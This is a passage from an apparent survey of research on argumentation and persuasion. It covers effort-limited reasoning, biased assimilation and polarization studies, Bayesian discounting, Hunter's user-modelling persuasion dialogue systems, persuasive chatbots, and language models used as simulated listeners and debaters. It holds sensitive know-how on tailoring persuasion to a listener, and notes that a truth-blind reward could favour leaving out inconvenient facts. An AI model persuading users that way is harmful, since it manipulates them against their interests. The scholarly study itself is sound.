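| 3 | 49.1% | 44.6% | 59.8% |

These scores are less impressive than they look. Guessing that every student accepts the first and third insulin arguments and rejects the others would have been right about 75% of the time in the first experiment and 74% in the second. In the third, guessing that everyone accepts only the first argument would have been right 59% of the time. These guesses are made with hindsight, but they don't take attacks or values into account.

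The fourth experiment, with 74 students, compared two cases with the same attacks but opposite conclusions, acquitting X and convicting X. In each case, only about 40% of students accepted the argument that some of the evidence was illegal, although no other argument attacked it. Students' values alone predicted 64% to 77% of their choices, while the full theory predicted about 35%, even though the researchers counted the theory as right if a student chose any argument it allowed. Some students also changed how important they thought legality or evidence was when the conclusion flipped, with a slight tendency to favour the accused. The numbers are small, but if people adjust their values to suit a conclusion, a persuader can't treat their ranking of those values as fixed before the argument starts.

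### The cost of following an argument

In *Towards an Understanding of Human Persuasion and Biases in Argumentation*, Bisquert, Croitoru and colleagues (2016) model a listener's reasoning using the distinction, familiar from Daniel Kahneman's work, between slow logical reasoning and fast reasoning by association. In their model, every step takes effort, associations take less effort than logical steps, and a listener will put in only a limited amount.

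Their example concerns Miradoux, a variety of wheat. A listener who knows that Miradoux is a wheat can reason in two ways:

| Steps | Total cost | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| wheat has protein (10), protein is a nutrient (10), I like nutrients (1) | 21 | I like it |
| wheat has protein (10), I don't care about things with protein (3) | 13 | I don't care |

A listener willing to put in 25 units of effort can reach both conclusions and needs some way of choosing between them. A tired listener with the same beliefs, but willing to put in only 15, reaches only "I don't care". The householder may be in this position at the end of a working day. Thinking "That's just advertising" takes one step, but to see that C answers B, they have to recall how cold it gets in their town, compare that with minus 25, and infer that the pump will run.

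The group's *Substantive irrationality in cognitive systems*, also from 2016, classifies arguments by the mental effort needed to evaluate them. A listener can accept an argument if they have enough effort available to work out how its premises support its conclusion, but too little left to then find a counterexample. They can reject it if they have enough to find a counterexample, or too little to work out the support. When both are possible, the argument is *undecidable*.

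Suppose following an argument takes 15 units of effort and finding its flaw takes another 15. A listener with 10 units available rejects the argument because they can't follow it. A listener with 20 may accept or reject it, depending on which task they try first. A listener with 30 follows it, finds the flaw and rejects it. The flawed argument is therefore most likely to persuade a moderately attentive listener, whereas an argument without a flaw persuades anyone with at least 15 units available. A persuader who simplifies an argument helps a tired listener follow a good one, but may also lead them to accept a bad one.

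The costs in the wheat example are round numbers chosen for illustration, and the 2016 talk lists an empirical study as future work. The group collected the associations with an online game, so these have some basis in data. Non-experts' associations with pasta quality began with Italy, while experts' began with yellowness. *Formalizing Cognitive Acceptance of Arguments* (2017) applies the approach within a French national project on durum wheat.

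### Arguments that appear and vanish

The argument graphs described so far do not change during a dialogue. *Abstract Argumentation / Persuasion / Dynamics* (Arisaka and Satoh, 2017) adds acts of persuasion that change which arguments are present. One kind *converts* the listener, who drops one argument and takes up another. A weaker kind *induces* a new argument without removing an old one.

In their example, Mrs Y plans to buy a girl called Elma a shoulder bag. Mr Z argues that they should get a piano, which would change Mrs Y's plan to a trip to a music shop. Mr X has said that Elma doesn't like music. Mrs Y can resist Mr Z's persuasion if she takes this into account, but he can succeed if she doesn't, even though Mr X's argument is still available.

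The condition is stricter than the grounded game's. An argument can persuade a listener only if no argument they take into account attacks it, even one that has itself been defeated. A householder who keeps B in mind therefore can't be persuaded by A, even if they accept that C answers B. The salesperson would have to get the householder to drop B, perhaps by replacing it with the weaker claim that *some* heat pumps fail in severe cold. Similarly, in the reinstatement experiments, an objection continued to lower people's confidence after it had been answered.

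The order in which persuaders reach a listener also matters. If a boiler salesman has already talked a householder out of waiting until spring, the heat-pump salesperson who comes later no longer has that plan to change.

### Juries that hear different answers

A listener can also misjudge an exchange by mistaking one kind of move for another. *Bias in Semantic and Discourse Interpretation* (Asher and Paul, 2018) discusses a press conference at which reporters asked whether a friend had bought suits for Senator Coleman. His spokesman, Cullen Sheehan, replied that the senator had reported every gift he had ever received, and kept repeating this whatever they asked.

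Asher and Paul imagine two juries. One starts undecided about whether Sheehan is honest, takes the sentence as an evasion, and ends up thinking he is dishonest. The other starts nearly sure that he is honest, takes the same sentence as an indirect answer, and ends up even more sure. Both update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability based on evidence.

As an invented example, suppose both juries agree that a dishonest spokesman is twice as likely as an honest one to repeat himself like this. A jury that initially saw a 50% chance that he was honest should lower its estimate to 33%, and one that started at 90% should drop to 82%. The juries still disagree, but both now think he is less likely to be honest. The second jury can move from 90% to 95% only if it thinks an honest spokesman is about twice as likely as a dishonest one to give this reply.

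The second jury reaches that reading because it already trusts Sheehan, and then counts the reading as further evidence that he deserves trust, so it uses the same opinion twice. A more careful jury would recognize that the sentence was ambiguous and ask how likely an honest man and a dishonest man would each be to say it. Using Bayes' rule therefore doesn't by itself make the second jury's conclusion reasonable.

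In Asher and Paul's games, the jury also sets the winning conditions, so an attack that works before one jury can fail before another. They call a jury *disinterested* only if it starts with symmetrical beliefs about the two players and would reverse its verdict if they swapped all their moves. It must also ignore insults and judge attacks by their evidence and logic. Even a disinterested jury can accept a false account, because the losing player may have missed a fatal flaw in it.

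Asher and Paul prove that two players who care only about the truth, and who have all the facts, will eventually agree even if they began with different beliefs. The result depends heavily on its rules for changing one's mind, which require a player who can't rebut the evidence against a belief to give that belief a probability of zero. Callicles would have broken that rule, and so would most people who ask for time to think about an objection before giving up a belief.

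### Two studies of the death penalty

The best-known experiment on biased perception is in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). Supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two invented studies, one finding that it deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. Each side thought the study that supported its view was more convincing and had better methods, which Lord and colleagues called *biased assimilation*. Participants also reported that their views had become stronger, so the same mixed evidence seemed to have pushed the two sides further apart, an effect called *attitude polarization*.

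Biased assimilation concerns how people rate arguments, and polarization concerns what they believe afterwards. The first has held up much better than the second.

Banisch and Shamon (2022), in *Biased processing and opinion polarization*, analyse a 2017 online experiment with 1,078 people in Germany. Each person read seven arguments for and seven against one way of generating electricity, such as coal or offshore wind, and rated how persuasive each argument was. Among both those who began in favour and those who began against, most people found their own side's arguments more persuasive. The difference was largest among people with extreme views. If we treat the ratings as a verdict on a debate, each camp thought its own side had won. Supporters of two candidates could disagree in the same way about who won an election debate, even if they all heard it correctly.

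Banisch and Shamon modelled how such ratings affect attitudes. In their model, a person holds some of eight arguments about a technology, four for and four against. The person's attitude *o* is the number of favourable arguments they hold minus the number of unfavourable ones, and runs from −4 to +4. The person then hears all eight arguments, adopting each new favourable one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βo)) and each new unfavourable one with probability 1/(1 + e^(βo)), where β measures the bias. At β = 0, both probabilities are one half.

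Someone with an attitude of +2 has one favourable and three unfavourable arguments left to adopt, on average across the combinations of arguments that produce that attitude.

| Bias β | Chance of adopting a favourable argument | Chance of adopting an unfavourable argument | Expected change in attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.31 | −0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.17 | +0.33 |

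An unbiased reader becomes more moderate, because most of the arguments that are new to them come from the other side. A mildly biased reader also becomes more moderate, but by less. A strongly biased reader adopts so few of the other side's arguments that their attitude becomes more extreme. The expected change in attitude is 2 tanh(βo/2) − o/2, where o is the reader's current attitude and β is the strength of their bias. When β exceeds 0.5, people near the middle become more extreme instead of more moderate.

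The value that best fitted the whole experiment was about 0.5, almost exactly on the boundary. It was clearly lower for gas and biomass, and slightly higher for coal, solar and both kinds of wind. Banisch and Shamon speculate that this is because the public has argued about coal, solar and wind for longer. The participants were volunteers who don't represent the German population, and another kind of model might fit better. But the results suggest that studies of polarization may disagree because the bias in ratings, even if present every time, is too weak on some topics to push attitudes apart.

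The same boundary appeared when Banisch and Shamon simulated groups of 100 people passing arguments to one another. A weak bias brought the whole group to one extreme in under a tenth of the time that unbiased groups took to agree. A bias above 0.5 could split the group into two hostile camps, and the split lasted longer when the bias was stronger.

### How often people move away from the evidence

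Lord and colleagues had asked people how much their views had changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and found substantial biased assimilation, and polarization in the changes that people reported on capital punishment. But Velez and Liu (2024) recount in *Confronting Core Issues* that researchers failed to reproduce the polarization when they measured attitudes before and after instead of asking about change. A person who has spent half an hour finding fault with the other side's study may well feel more certain without having changed their view.

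*Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* distinguishes polarization proper, where people move from a moderate position to an extreme one, from cases where people with no position adopt a moderate one. Earlier work had counted the two together. Polarization proper did occur, but infrequently.

Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash*, ran three large experiments and randomly varied what people read or watched. One followed the 1979 procedure but also gave some people two reports on the same side. On a seven-point scale, these were the effects of each report on the belief that capital punishment reduces crime:

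| Group | Report that it deters | Report that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| liberals | +0.30 | −0.18 |
| moderates | +0.16 | −0.36 |
| conservatives | +0.11 | −0.50 |

The positive effects for moderates and conservatives are too small to distinguish from zero, but all six effects are in the same direction as the evidence. Conservatives began with the strongest belief in deterrence, and their belief weakened the most when a report contradicted it. Their support for capital punishment fell by only about half as much as their belief that it deters crime, which is reasonable for anyone who also supports it as a just punishment. This is another case in which an argument changes a belief more than the decision the belief was supposed to justify.

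In another of the experiments, videos opposing a higher minimum wage lowered people's preferred minimum wage by about $1.38 an hour among Democrats and $1.05 among Republicans. The only hint of backlash was in the gun-control experiment, among people who said the issue was unimportant to them, and it disappeared once Guess and Coppock corrected for multiple comparisons.

People might polarize on the issues they care about most, which for most people aren't gun control or the minimum wage. Velez and Liu tested this by asking participants which issues mattered most to them and having GPT-3, an early large language model, write arguments about those issues. Short, neutral arguments on both sides didn't polarize participants and made them somewhat less certain. A paragraph arguing against a participant's view slightly weakened their attitude. Attitudes hardened only when the model attacked participants'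 positions with open contempt.

Velez and Liu measured attitudes differently in their earlier and later experiments, which makes the results harder to compare. But in their last experiment they randomly assigned people to a calm or a vitriolic counterargument, and again only the vitriolic one strengthened attitudes. So hearing C is unlikely to make the householder who dismisses it more opposed to heat pumps, unless the salesperson also insults them.

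### When it is rational to discount an argument

A Bayesian can defend much of biased assimilation, even though it looks like a fault. Someone who already has strong evidence that heat pumps fail in the cold has some reason to think that a test finding the opposite went wrong. People reason the same way when they doubt a bathroom scale that shows a weight far from what they expected, and this is generally accepted as sensible.

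Suppose the householder thinks there is a 20% chance that the pump would cope with the winter, and their sister thinks there is an 80% chance. Both think there is a 50% chance that the test is reliable. A reliable test always gives the right result, while an unreliable one passes or fails the pump with equal probability. Both then learn that the pump passed.

| | Pump copes, before | Pump copes, after | Test is reliable, before | Test is reliable, after |
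|---|---|---|---|---|
| householder | 20% | 43% | 50% | 29% |
| sister | 80% | 92% | 50% | 62% |

They agreed about the test beforehand and now disagree about it, as Lord and colleagues' participants disagreed about the two studies. Yet both reasoned perfectly, and both became more confident in the pump. Different ratings of the same argument are therefore weak evidence of bias.

Polarization is harder to defend in this way. If a second, independent test of the same kind found that the pump failed, the two results would cancel, and the householder and their sister would return to 20% and 80%, no further apart than they began. People with more complicated background beliefs can sometimes diverge rationally, but only if they disagree about what the evidence means, as the two juries did, and not just about how likely the conclusion was.

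Distrust of the source works similarly. If the householder thinks salespeople always claim their product passed a test, the claim is no evidence and they should ignore it. A weak argument may even reasonably lower their confidence, if they expected a good salesperson to have a better one. A change in confidence in the "wrong" direction is therefore a reason to suspect bias, but doesn't prove it.

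Researchers get better evidence by asking people what they think before telling them the result. The householder could read how the laboratory ran the test, say how reliable it is, and then learn that the pump passed. Based on their earlier answers, their belief should fall from 50% to 29%. If they now say 5%, they have overshot by 24 percentage points.

Changing who presents C helps distinguish distrust from bias. A householder who ignores C from the salesperson but accepts it from a consumer organisation distrusted the salesperson. One who ignores it from everyone, yet believes any neighbour with a story about a frozen pump, has some other reason for ignoring it. A householder who accepts C from the same salesperson the next morning may only have been tired, as in the model of Bisquert and colleagues.

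Another sign of bias is where people look for faults. Edwards (1996) takes up Lord and colleagues' suggestion that people accept arguments that fit their beliefs at face value and scrutinise those that don't. Checking a surprising claim more carefully can be a sensible use of time, but someone who looks for flaws on only one side is wrong to conclude that the other side has none.

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that such biases come from a failure to consider possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. The householder could ask whether they would have called the test "just advertising" if the pump had failed it. If they had good grounds for doubting the laboratory, the question should make little difference to their judgement, but if they had never thought about whether the laboratory was reliable, they may start to take the test seriously.

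The clearest evidence of bias comes from influences that carry no information about the subject. *When beliefs yield* reports results suggesting that biased assimilation comes partly from a wish to protect one's identity. Suppose the householder has spent years telling the neighbours that heat pumps are a fad. If they would accept C as an answer once it was no longer embarrassing to do so, their doubts were not about the test.

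## Systems that choose arguments from a model of the listener

A salesperson who follows the rules of a dialogue game has no reason to stop bringing up the cold-weather test, because it wins the argument every time. A good salesperson would see that the householder thinks the test is advertising, and would try something else. The computer scientist Anthony Hunter and several colleagues have built programs that try to do this. The programs still use Dung's argument graphs to map what people might say to each other, but they don't use a semantics to determine whether they have persuaded anyone.

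*Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, 2021) describes a system of this kind that argues about university tuition fees. Hadoux and his colleagues wanted to predict how a person is likely to respond, not to say when the person ought to be persuaded, and Polberg and Hunter's flu-vaccine data had given them reason to doubt that an argumentation semantics would predict this well. The system therefore asks the user how strongly they believe the claim before and after the conversation, instead of working out the result from the transcript.

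The system uses estimates of what the user believes and what concerns them in place of a semantics. A student who won't join a programme for giving up smoking may expect to become anxious and lose weight, or to overeat and gain weight. An adviser has to guess which, because the two beliefs need different answers. Concerns matter even when beliefs are the same. Suppose a fundraiser for a hospital stops a passer-by who looks like a professor, and who would probably believe both that the hospital funds cancer research and that it funds hearing equipment. If there is time to mention only one, the fundraiser should choose the research, because a professor probably cares more about it.

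Concerns resemble the values in Bench-Capon's frameworks, but the persuader uses them to choose between arguments that the listener might find equally credible, rather than to block attacks.

### What the system knows before the conversation

The *domain model* is the set of arguments. Hadoux and colleagues wrote 146 of them, drawing on newspapers and online forums, and arranged them in two overlapping graphs. One graph supports abolishing the £9,000 annual fee that most British universities charged at the time, and the other supports keeping it. An argument that defends the goal in one graph usually attacks the goal in the other. The system can therefore argue for whichever side the user opposes.

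The *user model* starts from other people's beliefs. The researchers divided the arguments into 13 groups and had 80 people rate every argument in a group from −5 to 5. They kept arguments that attack each other in separate groups, so that people would judge each one by itself.

An average rating would hide disagreements within the population. Most people were near the middle on whether everyone should help pay for universities because the whole economy benefits, but a minority held extreme views. The researchers therefore described beliefs in each argument with a mixture of *beta distributions*. These are curves over the range from 0 (certain disbelief) to 1 (certain belief), whose height at *x* is proportional to

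x^(α−1) × (1−x)^(β−1)

The curve has a single hump when α and β are both above 1, and rises towards both ends when they are both below 1. In the best fit for the argument about the economy, a hump centred on 0.5 had 85% of the weight and a curve that peaks at both ends had the other 15%.

To identify the concerns each argument raised, the researchers had at least 40 people tag it with up to three topics, such as fairness or student finances. Another 110 people ranked the topics by importance, on average putting education first and government finances last. They also answered ten personality questions and gave their age, sex, student status and number of children. The researchers used their answers to train a decision tree for each pair of concerns. A tree uses a few facts about a person, such as how conscientious they are, to estimate what proportion of similar people care more about, say,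 the economy than fairness. A new user can then answer the same questions instead of ranking a dozen concerns.

### Objections from a menu

The system first states its claim. The user sees a list of objections and ticks all the ones they agree with. If none fits, the user says whether they agree with the claim. The system replies to the ticked objections and lists possible answers to its replies. This repeats until one side has nothing more to say.

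Most dialogue games follow one objection to the end before taking up the next. Hadoux and colleagues thought this would keep people waiting for a reply to the objection that bothered them most, so their system can deal with several at once. It must answer every objection the user ticks in the first round. After that it may leave some objections unanswered, and it may open at most two lines of argument at a time that the user could still answer. The later rules exist because a complete reply can tire the user and long discussions tend to persuade less.

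The option to disagree without a listed reason is the move that Callicles lacked in the grounded game.

### Predicting the effect of a reply

To compare possible conversations, the system estimates how strongly the user would believe its claim at the end of each one. It does this for the whole conversation at once:

1. Each argument starts with a belief drawn from its beta mixture.
2. If the user believes at least one of an argument's attackers (above 0.5), the system multiplies the belief in the argument by 1 − *b* for each attacker, where *b* is the starting belief in that attacker.
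3. If the final belief in every attacker is 0.5 or lower, the argument recovers. The system multiplies the remaining distance to 1 by 1 − *r* for each attacker, where *r* is the final belief in that attacker, and adds the result.

Suppose the householder starts with a belief of 0.8 that the pump will cut the bills (A), 0.6 that heat pumps fail in the cold (B), and 0.7 that this pump passed its test (C). B lowers belief in A to 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and C lowers belief in B to 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Because the householder no longer believes B, belief in A rises to 0.32 + 0.82 × 0.68 = 0.88.

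That is higher than the 0.8 it started from, but Hadoux and colleagues wanted a defended argument to end up below its original level, as it did in the Dubai experiments. Their example uses the same three numbers and ends at 0.71, but only because belief in B rises back to 0.43 before A recovers. The stated rule doesn't allow that rise while the user believes C.

The system also gives the conversation a *concern score*. For a single reply that addresses one concern while passing over a reply that addresses another, the score is 1 minus the proportion of people who care more about the concern it passed over. With more replies and concerns, the system takes averages. It then computes

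reward = concern score × final belief in the claim

so a conversation needs to do reasonably well on both to get a high reward.

Say the salesperson could answer B with either C or "the manufacturer pays for any repairs for ten years" (R). C is about keeping warm and R is about money, and 70% of people like this householder care more about money than about keeping warm.

| Reply to B | Belief in the reply | Predicted belief in A | Concern score | Reward |
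|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, the cold-weather test | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.3 | 0.26 |
| R, the free repairs | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.7 | 0.59 |

The system would choose R, although the householder finds C more credible. If the householder believed R at only 0.4, R would not weaken B, and A would stay at 0.32. The reward for R would then fall to 0.22, and the system would choose C. Both choices depend on an estimate of the householder's priorities that comes entirely from other people.

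### Searching through possible conversations

The best reply also depends on what the user might say next, as with the backup heater. With more than a hundred arguments and users who can tick several at once, there are far too many possible conversations to check.

*Monte Carlo tree search*, which also helped the program AlphaGo to play Go, samples them instead. The search starts from the current point in the conversation and repeats four steps:

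1. Follow a path through the moves already explored, favouring those with good results so far but sometimes trying neglected ones.
2. On reaching the edge of the explored part, add the moves that could come next.
3. Play out the rest of the conversation against a simulated user.
4. Compute the reward and credit it to every move along the path.

After 1,000 rounds, the system gives the most promising reply, waits for the real user's answer, and searches again from there. People waited between half a second and five seconds for each reply.

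The program uses the user model to simulate the user. For each objection on the menu, it draws a belief from the beta mixture, and the simulated user holds the objection if that belief is above 0.5. The program ranks the held objections by belief and concern, then has the simulated user state a random number of them, possibly none, starting from the top. Like Black and Hunter's listener, the simulated user may therefore keep an objection private, but every objection has to come from the graph. If E (the householder's move next year) isn't in the graph, no simulated user can hold it as an objection.

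### The tuition-fee experiment

Hadoux and colleagues recruited 261 British adults, and 245 of them produced usable conversations. Each person answered the personality and background questions, then set a slider between −3 and 3, in steps of 0.01, to show how far they were for or against abolishing the fees. They could not leave the slider at zero, and they set it again after the conversation. The baseline system used the same graphs and menus but picked its replies at random from those that attacked something the user had just ticked.

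| | Planning system | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| people | 126 | 119 |
| average shift towards the system's side | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| moved towards it | 51.6% | 48.7% |
| did not move | 7.1% | 14.3% |
| moved away | 41.3% | 37.0% |

The change between the two slider positions was statistically significant for the planning system (p = 0.018) but not for the baseline (p = 0.84). Hadoux and colleagues conclude that tailoring a conversation to the user makes it more persuasive, but they call the gain modest.

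Even that seems too strong. The tuition-fee experiment tested each system against no change, but didn't test the two systems against each other. Their averages differ by 0.023 on a six-point-long slider, and one result can be significant and the other not even when the underlying effects are the same. Detecting a difference that small would take thousands of people. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* reports trials of language models with almost 77,000 participants, so experiments of that size are feasible. The tuition-fee experiment also had no group that skipped the conversation, so some of the movement in both groups may come from people failing to return a very fine slider to its earlier position.

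The same data allow a fairly direct comparison of formal wins with changes of belief. In 181 of the 245 conversations, the system answered every objection the user raised, so its claim belonged to the grounded extension and it won by the standard of a dialogue game. Of the 181 users in those conversations, 96 moved towards the system's side, 67 moved away and 18 didn't move. For the planning system, the average shift in users' beliefs was about the same when it won (0.165) as when it didn't (0.152).

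For the baseline, the averages were 0.203 and 0.022, so winning may have mattered more there. But people with an unlisted objection could not end up in the winning group, and they may have been harder to persuade in the first place.

### Real objections and wrong guesses

In 15% of conversations with the planning system and 18% of those with the baseline, the user chose "disagree" and said that no listed objection applied. These users had a reason the designers hadn't thought of, or at least felt that none of the listed reasons was theirs, so the system had no counterargument to offer them on that point. Hadoux and colleagues take this as a sign that the graphs need more arguments.

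More arguments would help, but a longer menu takes longer to read and may introduce people to more objections they hadn't considered. A householder who has never thought about noise may start to after seeing the option "heat pumps are noisy". The number of users who chose "none apply" is a minimum for how many had an unlisted objection, since others might have ticked a box that was nearly right, or ticked one just to continue.

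The user model can be wrong without any such warning. The beta mixtures describe a population, so the system could plan for a user near the middle while talking to one of the minority with extreme views. The system also treats concerns as fixed during a conversation, but some students in the experiments on illegal evidence changed how important they thought legality was when the conclusion changed. Because the baseline lacked the belief estimates, the concern scores and the search, the experiment could not show which of the three made a conversation succeed or fail.

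### Letting people type

A system can let people reply in their own words instead of choosing from a menu. Two systems built at University College London took opposite approaches to this. The first, described in *Impact of Argument Type and Concerns in Argumentation with a Chatbot* (Chalaguine, Hamilton and colleagues, 2019), was a chatbot that argued with meat eaters for eating less meat but could not interpret anything they wrote.

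They began by asking 40 meat eaters why they ate meat and got 111 answers, the most common of which was "it tastes good". Other people, mostly vegetarians, then supplied counterarguments. Some were direct denials (a raw chunk of meat doesn't taste good, so the taste comes from the seasoning), some were suggestions to try one meatless day a week, and some were about the consequences for health or the environment. Nobody checked whether the counterarguments were true.

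One version of the chatbot gave only counterarguments that matched the user's main concern, either health or the environment, and the other didn't take concerns into account. Chalaguine and colleagues found that the matching version had more effect on people's intention to eat less meat. An intention is closer to behaviour than a belief about tuition fees is, but the study didn't track whether people went on to eat less meat.

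Chalaguine and Hunter (2020), in *A Persuasive Chatbot using a Crowd-Sourced Argument Graph and Concerns*, returned to tuition fees with a Facebook chatbot that did read what people typed. It used a graph built from 1,288 crowdsourced arguments. The chatbot looked for the argument in the graph most similar to the user's message, using a numerical measure of text similarity, and replied with one of that argument's attackers. The strategic version chose an attacker that addressed the same concern as the user's message, while the baseline chose at random. If either version found no suitable reply, it fell back on a list of seven general arguments for keeping the fees.

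Fifty people talked to each version and rated their agreement with keeping the fees on a five-point scale, before and after.

| | Strategic chatbot | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| moved towards keeping fees | 23 | 4 |
| did not move | 26 | 41 |
| moved away | 1 | 5 |
| total movement, in scale points | +31 | 0 |

This is a much larger difference than the menu system produced on the same topic, but it calls for some caution. The researchers used conversations with the baseline to train the part of the strategic chatbot that recognises concerns, so the two groups seem to have taken part at different times and may have differed in other ways. A five-point scale also misses small changes that a fine slider picks up.

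The users' other answers make the result more puzzling. Only 10 of the 50 people who talked to the strategic chatbot said it had addressed all their points, compared with 13 for the baseline, and about the same number in each group felt understood by the chatbot. On average, seven of the strategic chatbot's twelve arguments per conversation came from the fallback list. But 31 people found its arguments relevant, compared with 21 for the baseline. If the effect is real, addressing something a person cared about seems to have mattered more than answering all their points.

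*Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a 2021 successor that uses a much smaller graph of arguments, organised around concerns. The survey takes this system as evidence that a persuasive chatbot doesn't need large amounts of data.

Rosenfeld and Kraus had already trained a program to predict which argument a person would use next. Their strategic agent, SPA, used machine learning and an argument graph to plan whole conversations. It chose its moves by *Markovian* optimisation, in which a planner assigns probabilities to the situations each move might lead to and picks the move with the best expected outcome. In two field experiments with more than 100 people, SPA persuaded people significantly more often than a baseline agent did, and no worse than people persuaded each other. The tuition-fee studies did not include a comparison with human persuaders.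 However, the SPA experiments had so few participants that SPA could still be more or less persuasive than people are.

### Simulated listeners

Every planner of this kind needs a stand-in for the listener, since it can't try a thousand conversations on the householder. A language model is an obvious candidate because a developer can tell it to play a person with a given opinion. The danger is that the planner learns what persuades the stand-in, which may not persuade the householder.

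In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) first had GPT-5 argue with people and asked them to rate their belief from 0 to 100 after each of its messages. Among the people whose ratings they grouped, about half barely changed their ratings. The rest shifted a good deal early on and then drifted part of the way back. A simulated listener whose belief shifts slightly after each good argument would resemble neither group.

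They then built a simulated listener around a *Bayesian network*, a graph of related beliefs with probabilities for how each affects the others. For the claim that social media are making people stupid, one related belief might be that short videos reduce attention span. When a message arrives, a language model splits it into separate points and estimates which beliefs each point affects and how strongly. The network updates its probabilities, and the language model writes a reply that fits them. Some simulated listeners respond mainly to logic, others to emotion or to authority.

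Moore and colleagues compared this with a plain language model simulating the listener, and with one that had a description of the network in its instructions but did no calculation.

| Test | Belief network | Model shown the network | Plain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| human-likeness out of 100 (real people: 80.0) | 81.3 | 64.2 | 64.7 |
| error in matching a particular person (using another person: 0.151) | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
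| gap between arguing for and against a claim | 0.077 | 0.236 | 0.154 |
| extra movement when the persuader only repeats the claim | −0.069 | +0.098 | +0.076 |

The human-likeness scores are less impressive than they look because the judge was another language model, from the same family as the one that wrote the network's replies. The second row gives a harder test, which compares each simulation with a real person who started from similar beliefs. The three simulations hardly differ on this test. They did about as well as guessing from another person with similar beliefs, which suggests that people's starting beliefs don't closely determine their final ones. The test covered a single claim and 76 people, and Moore and colleagues treat it as a pilot.

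The last two rows show faults that would mislead a planner. In one case, the model shown the network moved from 0.01 to 0.93 when GPT-5 argued that felons should regain the right to vote, but stayed at 0.99 when GPT-5 argued the opposite. Moore and colleagues also ranked six persuaders: five strong language models and a script that only stated that the claim was true (or false). The script came first against the model shown the network, second against the plain model, and last against the belief network. Training a persuader on either of the first two might produce one that repeats itself.

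*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared language models' judgments with changes of mind that people had reported themselves. On ChangeMyView, people who post a view can award a mark to a reply that changed it. The study used 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, with only one reply in each pair having earned the mark. Eight models played the original poster and judged each reply separately.

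The models were right between 54% and 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 (GPT-4o-mini) to 0.178 (GPT-5.5). Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted as persuasive many replies that had not persuaded the author, while GLM-4.7 rejected many that had. Yet the models agreed with each other considerably more than any of them agreed with people, so averaging several models would not remove their shared errors.

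Chen and colleagues also looked at what made a reply persuasive. People and models both favoured longer replies and replies with links. But people were more likely to reward replies that added something new, whereas models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also gave too much weight to credibility and too little to emotion. This is compatible with Moore and colleagues' small sample, in which messages that relied on authority were associated with less change in belief. A planner tested on language models could therefore learn to cite experts when a new argument would be more persuasive to people.

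Some of the disagreement may come from the forum's records, since an author can change their mind without awarding a mark, or fail to read a reply. The models also had only the post to go on, and a human stranger given the same task might not do much better. But a planner usually has no more information about its users than these models had about the authors, so the result is a reason for caution about using a model as a stand-in for a user.

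### The price of knowing the listener

A better user model usually needs more information about the user. In the tuition-fee study, people had to describe their personality and family before the system would argue with them, and the average gain over random replies was only 0.023, if there was any gain at all. A commercial system could get similar information from purchase records or old conversations without asking. Hadoux and colleagues suggest matching users to groups with data already held about them, such as a medical record. They also cite research in which patients seemed more truthful with a program than with a human specialist. That truthfulness would make such a program more useful to a doctor and its records more sensitive.

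Chalaguine and Hunter's chatbot asked for much less information. It used no personality test, only inferring a concern from the message the user had just typed, and its measured effect was larger. The studies are too different to show that the extra questions were useless, but a designer would need some evidence that they help before collecting the answers. Typed messages can also reveal sensitive information, since a householder might tell a chatbot about the planned move before telling their employer.

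Moore and colleagues warn that an accurate simulation of listeners could help people study persuasion or manipulate others more effectively. The tuition-fee system's reward function includes the user's concerns and belief in the claim, but not whether the claim is true or good for the user. If a heat-pump system with the same reward function had information about E, it would earn no reward for telling the householder that the savings will go to the next occupant, and it could score well by talking about warm evenings this winter.

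## Being judged more persuasive

Much of the evidence that language models argue well comes from observers who read a transcript and say which speaker was more persuasive. Those observers may reward qualities other than those that win a formal dialogue.

### One set of debaters, two rankings

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, ranked the same debaters by formal wins and by a crowd's judgement. They built PERSUASIO, a platform on which people and language models debate in ordinary sentences under a version of Prakken's rules. A model labels each sentence as one of six moves, such as a claim, a *why* question or a concession. A debater wins if the opponent concedes the debater's opening claim or retracts the opponent's own. If neither happens within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a person takes part, the debate is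 a draw.

The debaters were 13 computer science undergraduates and nine language-model set-ups. Three models (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium) each appeared in three versions:

- *base*: the model writes its reply in one go.
- *multi-agent*: separate calls to the model work out which moves the rules allow, write candidate sentences for each, and pick the most persuasive combination.
- *retrieval*: the multi-agent version also draws on a store of earlier political arguments.

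The study included 192 debates, all on the trade-offs of government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. One side argued from the left and the other from the right. Models debated each other in 144 debates, students debated models in 36, and students debated each other in 12. The students didn't know whether their opponent was a person or a model.

For the second ranking, 3,234 people in Britain compared four-turn excerpts from different debates. They chose the more persuasive of two speakers arguing for the same political side. Seven people judged each of 1,386 pairs of excerpts, which gave 9,702 judgements.

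Both sets of results are records of who beat whom, and Robinson and colleagues turned each into a ranking with a *Bradley–Terry model*. The model gives every debater *i* a strength θᵢ and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

Two equally strong debaters each win half the time. A debater who is stronger by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one who is stronger by 2 wins 88%. A program finds the strengths that best fit the results, counting a tie as half a win for each side. It can rank two debaters who never met by using their results against common opponents. But a single number can't describe a student who does well against models and badly against other students.

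### Models first with the crowd

The crowd ranked all nine model set-ups above all 13 students, but a student ranked first by formal wins. Robinson and colleagues write that humans took six of the top ten places by formal wins, although their published ranking lists five.

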